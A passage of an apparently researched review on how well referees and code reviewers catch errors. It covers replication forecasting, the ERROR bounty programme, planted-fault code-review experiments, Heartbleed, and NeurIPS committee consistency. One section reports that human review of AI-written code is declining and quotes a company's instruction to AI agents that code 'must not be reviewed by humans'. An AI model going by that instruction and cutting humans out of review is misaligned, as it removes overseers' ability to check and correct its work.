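Referees could have missed these errors without being careless because, as Brodeur and colleagues note, they rarely see the data or the code. The reproduction teams had both and spent an average of 13 working days on each article, although the time varied greatly. A referee with about two hours and only the paper's text could not have found most of these errors.

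### Can people predict which results will replicate?

Many failures to replicate do not surprise other researchers. One way to measure what researchers expect is a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out only if a particular study replicates. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 70 cents, the traders collectively give the study about a 70% chance of replicating. Another way is to survey people for their estimates.

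*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the forecasts for 103 findings from four replication projects. Market prices and average survey answers correlated with the outcomes about equally (0.58 and 0.56). But in an earlier comparison described in *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, 71% of a market's predictions were correct, compared with 58% of a survey's.

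SCORE included two much larger forecasting efforts, covering 3,000 papers. Replication Markets used surveys and prediction markets, while the repliCATS project had small groups discuss each claim before giving estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compared the forecasts with the results of 37 replications.

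Forecasters do not seem to need much experience. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci and colleagues (2025) asked beginners and more experienced forecasters to predict the replicability of 100 claims, then ran 29 replications. The difference in accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant.

Even people outside the field predict replication somewhat better than chance. Social Science Space's *What Does It Mean if the Public Is Decent at Predicting Replication* (2020) is an interview about a study by Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers, who recruited 233 people without a doctorate in psychology. Some read only a short description of each finding, while others also saw its Bayes factor, which measures how much better the original data fit a real effect than no effect. Experts provided the descriptions,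 and this may have made the studies easier to judge.

| Forecasters | Replications used to check the forecasts | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets in four earlier projects | 103 | 73% |
| Replication Markets | 37 | 73% |
| repliCATS discussion groups | 37 | 68% |
| Experienced forecasters, COVID-19 claims | 29 | 61% |
| Beginners, COVID-19 claims | 29 | 69% |
| Laypeople with a description only | 27 | 59% |
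| Laypeople who also knew the strength of the evidence | 27 | 67% |

The figures for Replication Markets and repliCATS are medians across several ways of combining the forecasts. The 76% and 78% in the Center for Open Science's announcement are for the best-performing metrics. With only 37 outcomes, the gap between the two projects could easily be chance.

These percentages are hard to interpret without the replication rate. If half of the findings replicate, a person who makes the same prediction every time will be right half the time, so 73% is a clear improvement. But for the 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, someone who always predicted success would have scored 62%. Forecasters also tend to be too optimistic. *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences* puts their average estimates about ten percentage points above the actual replication rates.

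People seem to base their forecasts on fairly ordinary features of a study. The laypeople could judge whether a finding was plausible, and they did better when they also knew the strength of the evidence. Gordon and colleagues found that a study's original p-value was related to whether it replicated. Wintle and colleagues (2023), discussed in The Psychologist, asked small groups to forecast 25 claims and explain their reasoning. The more accurate participants considered a wider range of reasons and were more likely to mention effect size and the reputation of the research area.

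Automated systems have done worse at this task. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that the systems developed for SCORE failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not. In a later competition, the *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, median accuracy rose from 51% in the first round to 63% in the second. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, entrants' access to the results of earlier replications may have misled them in the third round, because the earlier replication rate was about ten percentage points higher than the new one.

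Referees can see nearly all the cues that human forecasters use, yet all of these findings were published. So decisions to publish do not fully use the information about reliability that is available to readers. The original referees may have had the same doubts as the forecasters but recommended acceptance because the question was important, or nobody may have asked them about those doubts. The NeurIPS guidelines, for instance, do not ask reviewers how likely a result is to hold up.

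Suppose a journal is considering 100 papers, 50 of which would replicate, and can get forecasts that are right 73% of the time, both for papers that would replicate and for papers that wouldn't. If it rejected every paper with an unfavourable forecast, 73% of the papers it accepted would replicate, up from 50%. It would also reject about 27% of the papers that would have replicated. Two or three referees might forecast less accurately than a market with many traders, so the real improvement could be smaller.

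A forecast also gives authors nothing specific to correct. Someone who gives a study a 30% chance of replicating may be reacting to a small sample and an implausible claim, without having found a mistake.

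## The ERROR programme: paying people to find mistakes

Finding a specific mistake in a published paper often requires the data, the code and days of work, and researchers have little reason to do this for someone else's paper. In February 2024 Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, and his colleagues began paying them to do it. Their programme, ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research), is an error bounty that pays checkers more for finding more serious errors. It is modelled on the bug bounties that companies such as Microsoft and Google pay to hackers who report security flaws.

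Elson thinks such a programme is necessary because science can't rely on coincidence to expose errors. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (August 2024) describes his example, a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that influenced austerity policies in Europe. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student, tried to reproduce it for a class assignment and discovered that a key calculation covered only 15 of the 20 countries it should have included. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the errors but maintain that their overall conclusion is sound.

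### How a review works

ERROR looks for influential psychology papers that other researchers keep citing. It originally considered only papers published from January 2015 onwards, but has since reviewed one from 2014. Scholars can propose papers they would like to check, according to Independent Women's *The war on error* (2024). Authors can't nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers.

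ERROR reviews a paper only if its authors agree. Elson explains in *The ERROR project* (2025), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, that data and code are often unavailable without the authors' help, and that asking permission makes the programme more acceptable to researchers. Authors who agree also commit to taking appropriate action if ERROR recommends it.

The reviewer then looks for mistakes in the code, differences between the code and the text, analyses that don't support the conclusions, and inaccurate citations. The authors can respond to the reviewer's report. According to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page, the programme, rather than the reviewer or the authors, decides how serious the errors are. ERROR publishes the report, any response from the authors, and the decision.

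| Who is paid | For what | Swiss francs |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Checking the paper | Up to 1,000 |
| Reviewer | Bonus that rises with the seriousness of the errors | Up to 2,500 |
| Authors | Answering questions and providing data | 250 |
| Authors | Bonus if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none | 250 |

ERROR pays its largest bonus for errors that lead it to recommend a retraction. The Brazilian research magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reports this bonus as US$2,835, roughly 2,500 francs, so a reviewer could apparently earn 3,500 francs in total.

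### What the reviews found

ERROR planned to publish 100 reviews in four years. A steady pace would have produced about 35 by July 2025, but Elson reported only four by then. At least six are now public. One found a major error, one found moderate errors and three found only minor ones. The other examined a paper by Fernbach and colleagues on genetically modified food. Passages from that review, quoted by a commenter on Gelman's blog, mention a few likely typos. Elson counted only one major error among the first four reviews, and it was in a different paper.

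The first review covered a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel, a neuroscientist at the University of Iowa, on tasks that measure how people stop themselves from responding. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* (2024) includes interviews with Wessel and his reviewer, Russell Poldrack of Stanford. Poldrack concentrated on the paper's literature review and checked 10% of the studies in it. He found a coding mistake in a figure, some overlooked studies and some wrongly copied values, none of which affected the results. Wessel contacted the journal's editor, who decided the errors did not warrant a correction.

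*Error report for Joel et al. (2017)* covers a study of whether a computer model can predict romantic attraction. The reviewer, Florian Pargent, reran the analysis and found small reporting errors, such as 38 predictors instead of 40. He also thought that one set of results made the model look too accurate. This did not change the paper's conclusions because the authors had also tested the model on an independent sample. ERROR did not recommend a correction.

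*Error report for Cikara et al. (2014)* found that the paper's code no longer worked. The reviewer repaired it and reproduced the main results, apart from small discrepancies in reporting and rounding. The original authors promised to post cleaned data and working code.

*Error report for Lades et al. (2020)* found more serious problems in a study of people's daily emotions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Lades et al. wrote that they had set a stricter significance threshold to correct for multiple testing, but they had applied it only in the supplementary materials. With the correction, 11 of the 42 significant results in the article itself were no longer significant. Lades et al. had also treated repeated answers from the same person as if they came from different people. Fixing this changed the significance of one result.

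ERROR rated these errors as moderate because they affected many results but not the main conclusions, and it recommended that the authors seek a correction. A referee who saw only the article would have had no reason to doubt its statement that the correction for multiple testing had been done.

### A review that found a major error

In 2018 Hehman and colleagues published a study of police killings across regions of the United States. They reported that Black people made up a disproportionate share of those killed in regions where White residents showed more implicit prejudice against Black people or associated them more strongly with weapons. They measured these attitudes with the Implicit Association Test, which uses response speed to estimate how closely people connect two ideas. According to the abstract, the relationship held after accounting for major demographic differences.

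The problem was the way they measured disproportionate killing. They used a difference between two proportions, roughly the Black share of people killed minus the Black share of the population. An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a Black resident is twice as likely as any other resident to be killed by the police, in both of these regions:

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
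| Black share of the population | 5% | 30% |
| Black share of people killed | 9.5% | 46.2% |
| Difference | 4.5 points | 16.2 points |

The difference is more than three times as large in region B, although the relative risk is the same in both regions. If White residents' prejudice also varies with the size of the Black population, an analysis may show a relationship between prejudice and killings that comes from population shares.

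The reviewer, Will Lowe, reproduced the analysis. *Error report for: Hehman et al. (2018)* explains that in a revised model that dealt better with population shares, racial prejudice was no longer significantly related to police killings, while weapons stereotypes still were. The original analysis therefore no longer supports the claim in the abstract, although this does not prove that prejudice is unrelated to killings. ERROR called this a major error and recommended that the authors ask the journal for a correction.

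Neither statcheck nor rerunning the original code could have caught this mistake. A referee could have questioned the measure after reading the methods section, but would have needed the data to show that the mistake mattered.

Hehman discussed the outcome publicly, and ERROR shared comments on social media from researchers who praised his response. Elson and his colleagues hope to encourage this reaction because they want researchers to treat errors as normal and correct them openly.

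### Why a bounty might work

An ordinary referee usually receives nothing for a review and gains nothing by finding an error. A bounty makes further searching worthwhile if the chance of success is reasonable. Wessel gives the example of a postdoctoral researcher who earns $58,000 a year, or about 230 francs per working day. With a maximum bonus of 2,500 francs, an extra day of searching would pay for itself if the researcher had at least a 9% chance of finding an error that earned the full amount.

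The bounty also changes the reviewer's task. Poldrack told The Transmitter that he was checking whether Wessel's study had been carried out correctly, not criticising its design or interpretation as he would in ordinary peer review, and that he enjoyed this more.

The basic fee is worth about four and a half days of the postdoctoral salary, but the Institute for Replication's teams spent an average of 13 working days on each article. Reviewers who do equally thorough work for ERROR must have motives besides money.

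Suitable reviewers are also hard to find, because they need the right technical skills and no conflict of interest with the authors. Many of those who qualify are doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, who could damage their careers by criticising senior colleagues, and a bonus of a few thousand francs is small compensation for that risk.

### What the results can't show

By August 2024 ERROR had selected 134 papers, but authors had agreed to a review of only 17. Most of the other authors did not reply. Some no longer had the data, and some said they could not legally share it. Researchers who know their files are disorganized also have a reason to ignore the invitation. The papers that ERROR reviews are therefore probably better than average for highly cited work in psychology.

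Six reviews are also too few to estimate how common major errors are. Even if the papers were a random sample, one major error in six would be compatible with a true rate from 0.4% to 64% (95% confidence interval).

Paying reviewers more for more serious errors gives them a reason to exaggerate. ERROR limits this by paying a fee whatever the reviewer finds and by judging the severity itself. The programme's own incentives are also mixed, because serious findings would help it persuade funders to support error checking, but harsh verdicts could discourage authors from taking part. Most verdicts published so far are mild, so there is little sign of exaggeration.

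A commenter on Gelman's blog suggested another way to abuse the system: authors could plant errors and share the bounty with a friend. Elson replied that the paper would first have to become influential, which makes the scheme a poor way to earn a few thousand francs.

A paper that does well in an ERROR review may still contain errors. After Poldrack's review, Wessel had his trainees recheck every study in his literature review. They found more mistakes and introduced new ones. Using a simulation, Wessel estimated a 96% chance that at least one error remained in his dataset.

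Remaining errors of that kind may be trivial, but a paid reviewer can miss serious ones as well.

### Checking without permission

Other investigators examine papers without needing the authors' agreement, so they can check work whose authors would never volunteer for ERROR. The best known include Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, who have exposed fraudulent research on their blog, Data Colada, since 2013. Investigators like these usually choose papers that already look suspicious, so the share in which they find problems is a poor guide to how common problems are in research generally. They may also have to work without the original data.

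They also have no agreement that the authors will respond. In *Error Report #3*, which he wrote separately from his work as one of ERROR's leaders, Hussey (2025) describes finding apparent errors in a widely cited psychology meta-analysis. He asked the journal's editor to begin an integrity investigation. The editor declined, but sent the critique for peer review and published it.

Corrections can take years. In *How academic journals profit from scientific mistakes* (The Jakarta Post, 2026), a group of researchers say that sampling errors led a 2023 paper in *Nature* to overstate how much forest had been lost to rubber plantations. Their correction appeared almost two years later, after other papers had cited the study 98 times.

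In 2019, one team told journals it had serious concerns about 172 clinical trials. More than five years later, journals had retracted only 22, according to a summary that ERROR shared. Systematic reviews, clinical guidelines and consensus statements had cited 135 unretracted trials 1,989 times.

*Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (Jané and Mvududu, 2026) describes a newer project, Audit Clinical Evidence, that also checks published trials. The project reports 139 violations of research integrity in its first two audits. The flawed trials had been cited in 26 clinical guidelines and 94 systematic reviews, which shows why it can be worth checking an influential trial. These figures don't measure how often trials contain such problems.

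### A bounty run by the author

Ruben Arslan, one of ERROR's founders, has also offered a bounty on his own papers. He explains in *Bug Bounty Program* that he set aside €2,500 and promised to pay within two months or argue that the reported problem was not a bug. He would post a note about every report and begin correcting or retracting a paper if the error was severe.

This arrangement avoids the difficulty of getting consent, and anyone can take part. Its weakness is that Arslan judges claims against his own work and pays for the ones he accepts. ERROR has someone else make that decision, but this requires more people and more administration.

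The Unjournal has a simpler system, in which researchers receive a fixed payment for evaluating papers. A comment on Gelman's blog says it aims to pay an average of $450 per evaluator. A fixed payment gives evaluators no financial reason to exaggerate errors, but also none to keep looking for them.

### The cost of auditing 1,000 papers

ERROR has a budget of 250,000 francs for 100 reviews, or 2,500 francs per paper. Its payment rates allow a more detailed estimate of the cost of reviewing 1,000 papers, assuming every reviewer receives the full fee of 1,000 francs.

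The middle column below assumes the same mix of errors as in the five reviews with known ratings, which gives 600 papers with minor errors, 200 with moderate errors and 200 with major ones. The bonuses used for minor, moderate and major errors are 250, 1,000 and 2,000 francs, which are guesses within the programme's published maximum. The other columns show the lowest and highest possible totals at the full fee.

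| Cost in Swiss francs | No errors found | Mixture of errors | Maximum bonus for every paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' fees | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Reviewers' bonuses | 0 | 750,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Payments to authors | 500,000 | 400,000 | 250,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | 2,150,000 | 3,750,000 |

The middle estimate is about $2.5 million at the exchange rate of August 2024, which works out to 10,750 francs for each major error found. The cost per major error depends heavily on how common major errors are. If reviewers found them in only 2% of papers, and minor errors in the rest, each major error would cost about 89,000 francs to find.

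These totals exclude the staff who select papers, recruit reviewers and judge the findings. More thorough checks would also cost more. At 13 working days per paper, 1,000 audits would take one person about 59 years, or $3.4 million in salary at Wessel's figure of $58,000 a year.

If authors agreed to audits as rarely as they did in ERROR's first six months, the organisers would have to request permission for about 7,900 papers to audit 1,000. A journal or funder could avoid most of these requests by requiring authors to share their data and code from the start.

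## Code review: what reviewers find in programs

Much research now depends on code, and the teams that reproduced studies in economics and political science found many coding errors that had passed peer review. Programmers have their own form of review, in which a colleague reads a change to a program before it is added to the shared version.

Code also makes it easier to measure what reviewers miss. A program that charges a customer the wrong price plainly contains a fault, whereas people can disagree about whether a paper's conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Researchers who plant a fault in a program can run it to confirm that it fails.

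### Reading a program and running it

*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (Basili and Selby, 1985) compared reading code with two ways of testing it. The 74 participants were 32 professional programmers at NASA and one of its contractors, and 42 students at the University of Maryland. The four test programs, which included a text formatter and a database of references, contained 34 faults. At least 19 were mistakes programmers had made while writing the programs, and the researchers planted some of the others.

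Each participant used three methods, each on a different program. In code reading, they worked out what each small part of the program did, combined these findings into a description of the whole program, and compared it with the specification. In functional testing, they ran the program on inputs they had chosen from the specification, without seeing the code. In structural testing, they chose inputs that would make every statement in the code run at least once.

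The professionals found an average of 1.24 more faults per program by reading the code than by testing it (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.75), a difference of 16 percentage points in the share of faults found. They also found more faults per hour by reading. The students found about as many faults by functional testing as by reading.

A tester can miss a fault by not choosing an input that triggers it or by overlooking the wrong output. Participants reported only 70% of the faults visible in their own test output.

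Reading the code also gave the professionals a better idea of how much they had missed. Their estimates of the share of faults they had found correlated strongly with the true share when they read the code (0.79), but not at all when they used functional testing. A team deciding whether to check a program again could therefore put some trust in a careful reader's estimate.

These results apply to slow, systematic reading in which reviewers compare the code against a written specification. Most reviewers today work less formally and often see only the changed lines.

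### Security flaws in ordinary reviews

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The researchers had planted an ordinary logical bug and one of two security flaws, each caused by not checking what a user typed in. They did not mention security to the reviewers.

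One version of the program had a flaw that allowed SQL injection, a standard textbook attack in which someone types text that changes a database command. Of the 80 reviewers who saw this version, 52 (65%) found the flaw. The other version failed to check a number, so users could gain an unintended benefit by entering a negative one. Only 14 of 66 reviewers (21%) found that flaw, although recognising it requires no special knowledge of security.

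The researchers then warned everyone that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what it was, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of those who had missed the SQL injection flaw, 13 (46%) now found it. Only seven of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number (13%) found it. Even after the warning, 60 of the 146 participants had not found their flaw.

Many who succeeded on the second attempt said they had needed a reminder to think about security. But a general warning helped much less when the flaw did not resemble a familiar attack. Eight people who missed the unchecked number thought the ordinary bug was the flaw they were supposed to find.

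### Prompts and checklists

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) describes a second experiment, which gave some reviewers the prompt before they started. The 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of code that registered website users. If the database reported an error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an algorithm that attackers can break.

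The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group's instructions did not mention security, and the researchers asked the other three to look for security problems. Two of those three also received a checklist. One got a general list of 22 items, and the other got a list of seven items chosen to fit this code. Both lists included items that pointed to the two flaws.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the weak algorithm |
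|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Prompt to look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Prompt and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Prompt and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints the last percentage as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

Across both flaws, reviewers found the flaw 12% of the time without a prompt and 54% of the time with one. Braz and colleagues describe prompted reviewers as eight times more likely to find a flaw, but eight is the ratio of the odds. The probability was about four and a half times as high, which is still a large effect for one added instruction.

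The checklists made no significant difference beyond the prompt, even though the developers had to work through them and the software warned them about unanswered items. In the medical journals' trials, a checklist did little when editors merely suggested it. But the experiment with developers was too small to rule out a useful benefit. For the weak algorithm, the tailored list raised detection by 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −13 to 28.

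Participants' explanations suggest why a checklist might add little. Without a prompt, those who missed the password in the log most often said they were focused on something other than security. With a prompt, most of those who missed the weak algorithm said they lacked the knowledge or experience. A reviewer who believes that MD5 is safe will approve it even if the checklist includes an item on whether the algorithm is secure.

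All four groups reviewed code that contained both flaws, so the experiment cannot show whether the prompt also caused false alarms. It also did not measure whether people looking for security problems pay less attention to other faults. In the 2021 experiment, nobody who had missed the ordinary bug noticed it after the security warning, which is weak evidence that they do.

### Size, order and speed

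Each of these experiments used a small piece of code, and none varied its length. Braz and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for larger changes, which require a reviewer to keep more in mind.

The best-known figures on how much code to review at once, and how fast, come from SmartBear, a company that sells code review software. After studying reviews at Cisco in the 2000s, it advised programmers to read no more than about 400 lines at a time, at no more than about 500 lines an hour. The study counted the defects that reviewers reported per line, but the total number in the code was unknown. A low count could mean that reviewers were careless or that the code was good, so these limits are rules of thumb and not measured detection rates.

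Evidence is mixed on whether people who spend more time find more errors. Basili and Selby found no relation between the total time participants spent and the number of faults they found. In the 2022 security experiment, people who took longer were more likely to notice the password in the log, but not significantly more likely to notice the weak algorithm. Extra time may help someone follow data through a program, but it won't help much if they don't know that MD5 is broken. It may also be that careful people both take longer and notice more.

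The order of files can matter too. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, and most developers start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) asked 106 developers to review five short files. The first and last files each contained a planted fault, and the researchers swapped these two files for half the participants.

One fault left level 2 out of a rule that should have given 10% off to customers at membership levels 2 to 4. The odds of finding this fault were 64% lower when its file came last. For example, if half of the reviewers would find it in the first file, about 26% would find it in the last. File position had no effect on whether reviewers found the other fault, a missing command that made the program add the wrong shipping cost.

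*First Come First Served* also reports that earlier files received more comments in 219,476 real changes to Java programs. This is weaker evidence, because a comment may not be about a fault. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) also distinguishes reviewers' activity from their effectiveness, but it misreports the experiment, stating that faults in the first file were 64% more likely to be found. In the example above, they would be almost twice as likely to be found. The effect also applied to only one of the two faults in the experiment.

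Reviewers probably read the files near the end of a long change less carefully. Authors can reduce the problem by splitting up the change or telling reviewers which file to read first.

### Heartbleed

One of the most serious faults ever to pass code review was in OpenSSL, a free library that a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic. The fault resembled the unchecked number in the 2021 experiment. In 2011 Robin Seggelmann, a German programmer, contributed a feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message along with its length, and the second sends the same message back.

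The code did not check whether the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a single byte and claim that it was about 64,000 bytes long. The server would then return that byte followed by the contents of adjacent memory, which could include passwords or the site's secret keys. The attacker could repeat this as often as they liked, usually without leaving a trace in the server's logs.

Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's main developers, reviewed the change and added it to the program on 31 December 2011. Seggelmann later said he had forgotten to check the length and that the reviewer had apparently not noticed either. OpenSSL released the feature in March 2012. The fault became public on 7 April 2014, when OpenSSL released a correction that made the program ignore any message whose stated length was too long.

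Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found the Heartbleed bug independently. Mehta was examining OpenSSL's source code, and the engineers were improving a tool for automatic security testing. Ordinary use would not have exposed the bug, because the length given in a normal request is correct and the feature then works as intended.

Both discoveries came from people who were looking for security problems, which fits the large effect of prompts in the 2022 experiment. A single incident can't show how often reviewers miss such faults, especially one that is famous because the review failed. It does show that a program can be open for anyone to read without a suitable person reading the right part of it.

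### A company that doubled its output with AI

AI tools have since made code much faster to write, which gives reviewers more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the engineers' output within a year. It covers 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026.

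The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mainly by relying on automated review:

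| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

People approved about half of all pull requests without writing anything, both before and after the change. The company's records do not show whether they had read the code carefully or not at all.

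The usual signs of trouble barely changed. The share of pull requests that developers merged into the program fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that reverted earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

That conclusion is reasonable but narrow. If the new review process had let through many faults that quickly broke the product, reverts should have increased. But a fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Heartbleed went unnoticed for more than two years, and the developers then repaired the code and kept the feature, so it would not have counted as a revert.

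The revert rate may barely rise even when review lets through more serious faults. Suppose weaker review lets a serious fault into an extra 1% of pull requests. If developers notice a tenth of these faults within the study period and revert half of the changes that caused the noticed faults, the revert rate will rise by only 0.05 percentage points. An increase that small would be hard to see in a monthly chart.

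Bug fixes are more informative than reverts, but also ambiguous here. After adjusting for differences between developers, the researchers estimate that AI use raised bug fixes per developer to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests in general. They could not tell whether these fixes corrected old bugs or new ones in AI-written code.

The researchers also looked at what developers did in the week after merging a pull request. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository after an AI-written change than after another change, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they may just have been busier. The researchers had no records of which files each fix changed, so they could not link fixes to particular faults.

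The company's figures show that it produced far more code with less human review and no visible collapse in quality, but not how many faults the AI reviewers found. A direct test would plant known faults in a sample of changes, before and after the move to automated review, and count how many the reviewers caught.

### How people review AI-written code

At this company, He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for their size. Those labelled as AI-written were just as likely as the others to receive a human review. They attracted about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first review to the final decision. The decline in human review therefore seems to come from the amount of code and the company's new procedures rather than from greater trust in AI-written changes.

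*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source projects for AI research and development, where the code is closer to AI safety. By mid-2026, 17% of pull requests in these projects contained traceable signs of AI use. The true share may be higher, since AI use doesn't always leave such signs.

Among the pull requests with no signs of AI use, about 80% got a formal review from someone other than the author, much as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. A few very active contributors with low review rates could explain this. Among "fleet operators", the study's term apparently for people who direct many AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

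These rates measure how often changes were reviewed, not how often reviewers caught errors. The planted-fault experiments show that a person can review 160 lines of code and miss a password written to a log file. The rates still matter because reviewers can't catch errors in changes they never read.

Some developers want to remove human review altogether. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between people who see human review as the bottleneck that keeps AI from delivering its promised gains and people who think humans must stay accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM tells AI agents in its instructions that code "must not be reviewed by humans".

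## Machine-learning conferences: time, expertise and workload

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which have to review thousands of papers within a few months. NeurIPS has twice measured the consistency of its decisions by sending some papers to two separate committees. A NeurIPS committee has at least three reviewers and an area chair, a more senior researcher who leads the discussion and recommends a decision.

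### The same papers, two committees

Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They chose about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and split the reviewers into two groups, which each reviewed these papers independently. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2021 conference with over five times as many papers, as they describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

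| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

In 2021 each committee accepted about 200 papers, but they had only 99 in common, so about half of the accepted papers would have been different on a second run. The committees agreed on most papers overall, but most of that agreement was about which papers to reject.

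The 580 papers in the 2021 column include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 26.6% of the remaining papers.

Many of the disputed papers were borderline. Beygelzimer and her colleagues showed area chairs and their supervisors the other committee's reviews and received feedback on 99 of the 203 papers. The chair said the paper could have gone either way in 48% of the responses, stood by the original decision in 45%, and thought the other committee was right in 7%.

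Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a reviewer's score is personal opinion. Their model treats a score as the sum of the paper's quality, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed the effect of leniency, about half of the remaining variation in scores came from quality and about half from personal opinion.

They note that this implies a correlation of 0.50, close to the 0.55 they observed between the two committees' average scores. But 0.50 is the correlation their model predicts between two individual reviewers. Averaging over three reviewers cancels out some personal opinion, so the model predicts a correlation of about 0.75 between committees. The real committees agreed less than that. This may be because committee members discuss the paper and move towards each other's scores, which makes a shared opinion look like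 quality. Huang (2026) describes this problem in his similar model in *The Review Lottery*.

### What disagreement reveals about missed errors

Disagreement between committees measures noise in their decisions, not how many errors reviewers miss, because two committees that overlook the same error will agree. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that accept whichever papers have the most references, which would make their decisions perfectly consistent but unrelated to merit. Two committees may also understand a paper equally well and disagree only about whether it is interesting.

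Even when disagreement comes from a real error, it says little about the detection rate. Suppose 100 papers each contain one fatal flaw, and a committee rejects a paper only if it finds the flaw. If the committees work independently, the results for two different detection rates are:

| Chance that a committee finds the flaw | Both find it | Only one finds it | Neither finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
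| 30% | 9 papers | 42 papers | 49 papers |
| 70% | 49 papers | 42 papers | 9 papers |

Each pair of committees disagrees about 42 papers, but the two weaker committees agree on accepting 49 flawed papers, while the two stronger ones agree on accepting only nine.

The 2021 experiment does include some direct evidence of missed errors. Chairs reported cases in which one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other missed. The conference accepted a paper reviewed by both committees if either wanted it, unless it had a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. Because of such flaws, the conference rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, including one chosen as a spotlight, a distinction for the best few percent of submissions.

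With a single committee, each of those four papers would have had an even chance of acceptance. That amounts to two papers in 882, or about 20 among the 8,765 submissions then under review. Those 20 would be just under 1% of the papers the conference accepted. The estimate is very rough because it rests on four cases. It also leaves out every flaw that both committees missed, so the real number is probably higher.

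Reviewers could also flag papers for ethical problems, which is closer to a test of detection than an overall verdict is. One committee flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Either committee alone would therefore have flagged only about half of the 42 papers that the two flagged together. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the small overlap to uncertainty about what deserves a flag.

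Agreement within a committee is not strong reassurance either. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

When one committee finds a flaw in a paper and rejects it, the next committee may have to find the same flaw again. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found that at least 427 later appeared elsewhere, many at other leading conferences. The authors may have corrected any errors first. But NeurIPS keeps the reviews of rejected papers private unless the authors release them, and in its current handbook NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers not to look for a paper's earlier reviews.

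### More submissions and more reviewers

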